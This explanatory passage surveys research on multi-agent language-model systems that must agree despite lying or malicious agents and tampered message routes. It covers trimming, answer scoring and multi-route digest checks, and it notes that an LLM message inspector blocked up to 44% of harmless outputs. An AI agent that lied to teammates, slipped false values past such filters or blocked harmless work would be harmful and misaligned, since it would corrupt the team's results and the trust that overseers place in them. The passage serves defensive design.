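Checking a network's robustness takes more work than counting its links. Each agent can be in one group, the other or neither, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to divide ten agents and about 3.5 billion ways to divide twenty. A designer can avoid searching through these divisions by linking every agent to every other, but the agents then send more messages.

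### Language-model agents that have to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* found that in groups without liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all agents agreeing on a number that one of them had originally proposed. The figure was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Telling the agents that liars might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

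The same study then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs per setting, and reports that even one liar made the success rate collapse. As in the groups without liars, failed runs usually reached the 50-round limit instead of settling on a bad number.

The liars had to send everyone the same message, so these failures don't illustrate the 3*f* + 1 bound. A program that took the median would have given all the honest agents the same number in one round, though not always one that an honest agent had proposed. The stopping rule may also have contributed to the failures, because a run ended only when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop. With four liars among twelve agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the liars refused.

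*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, by Anand and Pappas, tested whether trimming would help. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. In the trimmed version, a program removed the extreme proposals before the model saw the rest. The table shows successes out of ten trials at three temperatures, which control how random a model's output is.

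| Temperature | No liars, untrimmed | Two liars, untrimmed | Two liars, trimmed | Four liars, untrimmed | Four liars, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the untrimmed teams did better with four liars than with two, which is probably chance, given only ten trials. But the benefit of trimming is too large and regular to be chance, and it also appeared in a main experiment with 30 trials per setting.

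The test was easy for trimming, however, because the prompts told the liars to propose numbers near the top or bottom of the scale, which are the values the rule removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar whose proposals stayed within the honest range could get past the filter. They also found that trimming kept working with more than seven liars, although seven is the most that 15 honest agents can tolerate in theory. This result is consistent with the theory, because liars above that limit can defeat the team but won't necessarily do so.

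Trimming helped even when no agent lied. When the filter removed the six highest and six lowest values, success rose from six trials in ten to all ten. The filter left only the middle three of the fifteen proposals, so the program had already removed most of the disagreement.

Anand and Pappas also tried a network in which some agents weren't linked. They checked every way of dividing it into groups and found that it met the condition for trimming with up to four liars, but not with five. Agents mostly reached agreement when there were up to four liars, and less often when there were more, but trimming made little difference. The network was dense, so this is a weak test of robustness.

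### Surviving six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) seems to show that language-model agents can beat the classical limit. In its experiments, teams of seven often reached the right answer with six malicious members. Traditional agents, which only passed on fixed answers, failed when more than two or three were malicious. The researchers used ten questions per task, chosen so that a strong model would usually be right and a weak one often wrong.

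The malicious agents often gave correct answers. In the fully linked team on maths questions, 62.9% of individual answers were right before the agents talked. The one honest agent can account for at most 14.3 points of that, so the six malicious agents must have been right at least 57% of the time. They seem to have been a weaker model trying to answer correctly. The classical limit describes what a team can guarantee whatever the liars do, so a team that succeeds against milder opponents hasn't exceeded it.

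A second task tested whether agents could correctly judge requests as safe or unsafe. In the fully linked team, only 27% of answers were right at first, but 74% were right after discussion. Agents apparently recognised some correct answers when they saw them. This improvement depended on the network. In a star network with a malicious agent at the centre, the team got only one question in ten right.

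Zheng and colleagues proposed giving more weight to more confident agents. One version asks each agent how confident it is, so a lying agent can gain weight by claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues tested a confidence-weighted method against such a liar and compared it with their own method. In theirs, each agent scores the answers it receives from its neighbours, discards up to *F* of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

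Most of their teams had four agents on a strong model, two on a weak one and one liar. In the last test below, four strong agents faced three liars. The figures show how often the strong agents were right before and after six rounds of discussion in a fully linked team:

| Questions | Strong model | Senders report confidence | Receivers score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
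| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| HMMT-25, a maths competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The comparison is one-sided because Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of lie, which the confidence method can't handle. It still shows that a team shouldn't let senders decide how much weight their own messages get.

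In three of the four tests, the strong agents also did slightly worse after the discussion, even with the better method. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved every problem alone. The weaker agents benefited more, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%. For a team of seven, the discussion took 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven if each agent had answered without it.

Three liars among seven agents exceed the classical limit, but the team could still do well because a maths problem has a right answer that an agent can check for itself. If the agents had to choose between two equally good database designs, checking the designs would not tell them which one the others had chosen. They would be in the same position as A and B, and the limit would apply in full.

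### From numbers to plans and text

The relaying procedure for 3*f* + 1 agents works for text as well as numbers, because it only checks whether two reports are identical. But honest language-model agents rarely write identical plans. Ten agents that all favour the same design may describe it in ten ways, so a program that compares the texts would find no majority. The team can avoid this by voting on a short list of numbered proposals, provided every agent has the same list.

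Trimming can't be applied directly to plans, because they have no highest or lowest value and no average. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) avoids this problem by having some agents write answers and others score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. A program combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and picks the answer with the best combined score.

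For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16 and 17 and two liars give it 0, the median is 15, while the average would be 9.6. The method works as long as most evaluators are honest.

Honest evaluators can also be wrong. If each of five evaluators has a 20% chance of misjudging an answer and their mistakes are independent, at least three of them will misjudge it 5.8% of the time. If all five run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, that figure rises to 20%, which is no better than with one evaluator. The proof for the median covers lies by a minority of evaluators, but not errors they all share.

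Text also creates a problem that numbers don't, because a language-model agent that reads a convincing falsehood may repeat it as its own view. The classical results treat *f* as fixed and assume that an honest agent stays honest whatever it reads. If two liars each mislead one teammate, a team of ten built to withstand three liars has four unreliable agents. Lee and colleagues likewise count honest but mistaken agents towards the limit. A designer therefore has to estimate how many agents could be unreliable by the end of the discussion as well as at the start.

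As in a team that only has to survive crashes, an ordinary program can run the agreement procedure. Here it counts votes and checks signatures. The models may still choose a bad proposal, but they will all work from the same plan.

### Routes that fail together

The requirement is lower if the agents are honest and only the channel is suspect. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) deals with services that pass messages between agents and can read and change them. Encryption between an agent and such a service doesn't prevent this, because the service decrypts the message before passing it on.

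With MIRROR, an agent sends one message over several routes. If there are five, for example, three carry the full text and two carry only a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The receiver computes the digest of each full text, reads the other two digests directly, and accepts the message if more than half of the five match. A tampered route can deliver a changed text with a digest that matches it, but that digest will differ from those of the untampered majority.

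An honest sender puts the same message on every route, so only 2*f* + 1 routes are needed to tolerate *f* tampered ones. Dolev's connectivity condition requires the same number because true copies must outnumber false ones there too. MIRROR does not protect against a lying sender, since it would deliver the false message intact.

As with repeated messages, extra routes help only if they fail separately. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The table shows how often an attacker would control a majority of the routes:

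| Arrangement | Chance that a majority is compromised |
|---|---|
| One route | 10% |
| Five routes, one provider | 10% |
| Five routes, three providers (2, 2 and 1) | 2.8% |
| Three routes, three providers | 2.8% |
| Five routes, five providers | 0.9% |

Five routes through one provider are no safer than a single route. Splitting five routes among three providers protects against the loss of any one provider, but three routes, one through each, would give the same protection with less overhead. Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no single provider, region or organisation carry a majority of the routes. Following this rule requires knowing who runs the infrastructure behind each route, because two providers that look independent may rent the same servers and fail together.

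Ordinary outages use up the same safety margin. If two of five routes are compromised and a third is down, only two honest digests arrive. Neither the true version nor the false one has the required three votes, so the receiver rejects both and the team goes without the message.

In tests with five routes, altered messages never succeeded when the attacker controlled two routes and always succeeded when it controlled three. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the rule, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works. All five routes ran on one shared system, so the tests don't show whether real routes fail independently. The comparison with having a language model inspect every message is more informative. Inspection used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system, and in some tests it blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs. MIRROR used extra bandwidth but no extra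 tokens.

Signatures are stronger still, because they reveal tampering on a single route without a vote. Lun and colleagues recommend them where a team already has a way to manage keys. They worry that language-model agents tend to leak what is in their context, which could include a key. Keeping the key in the surrounding program, where the model can't read it, would reduce that risk.

The argument about shared providers applies to the agents as well as the routes. If ten agents run on one model and a flaw makes that model unreliable, *f* is ten. Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a team of ten can tolerate at most three faulty agents, so to survive the failure of any one model, it can run at most three agents on each. It therefore needs at least four models, and they must not share the same flaw.
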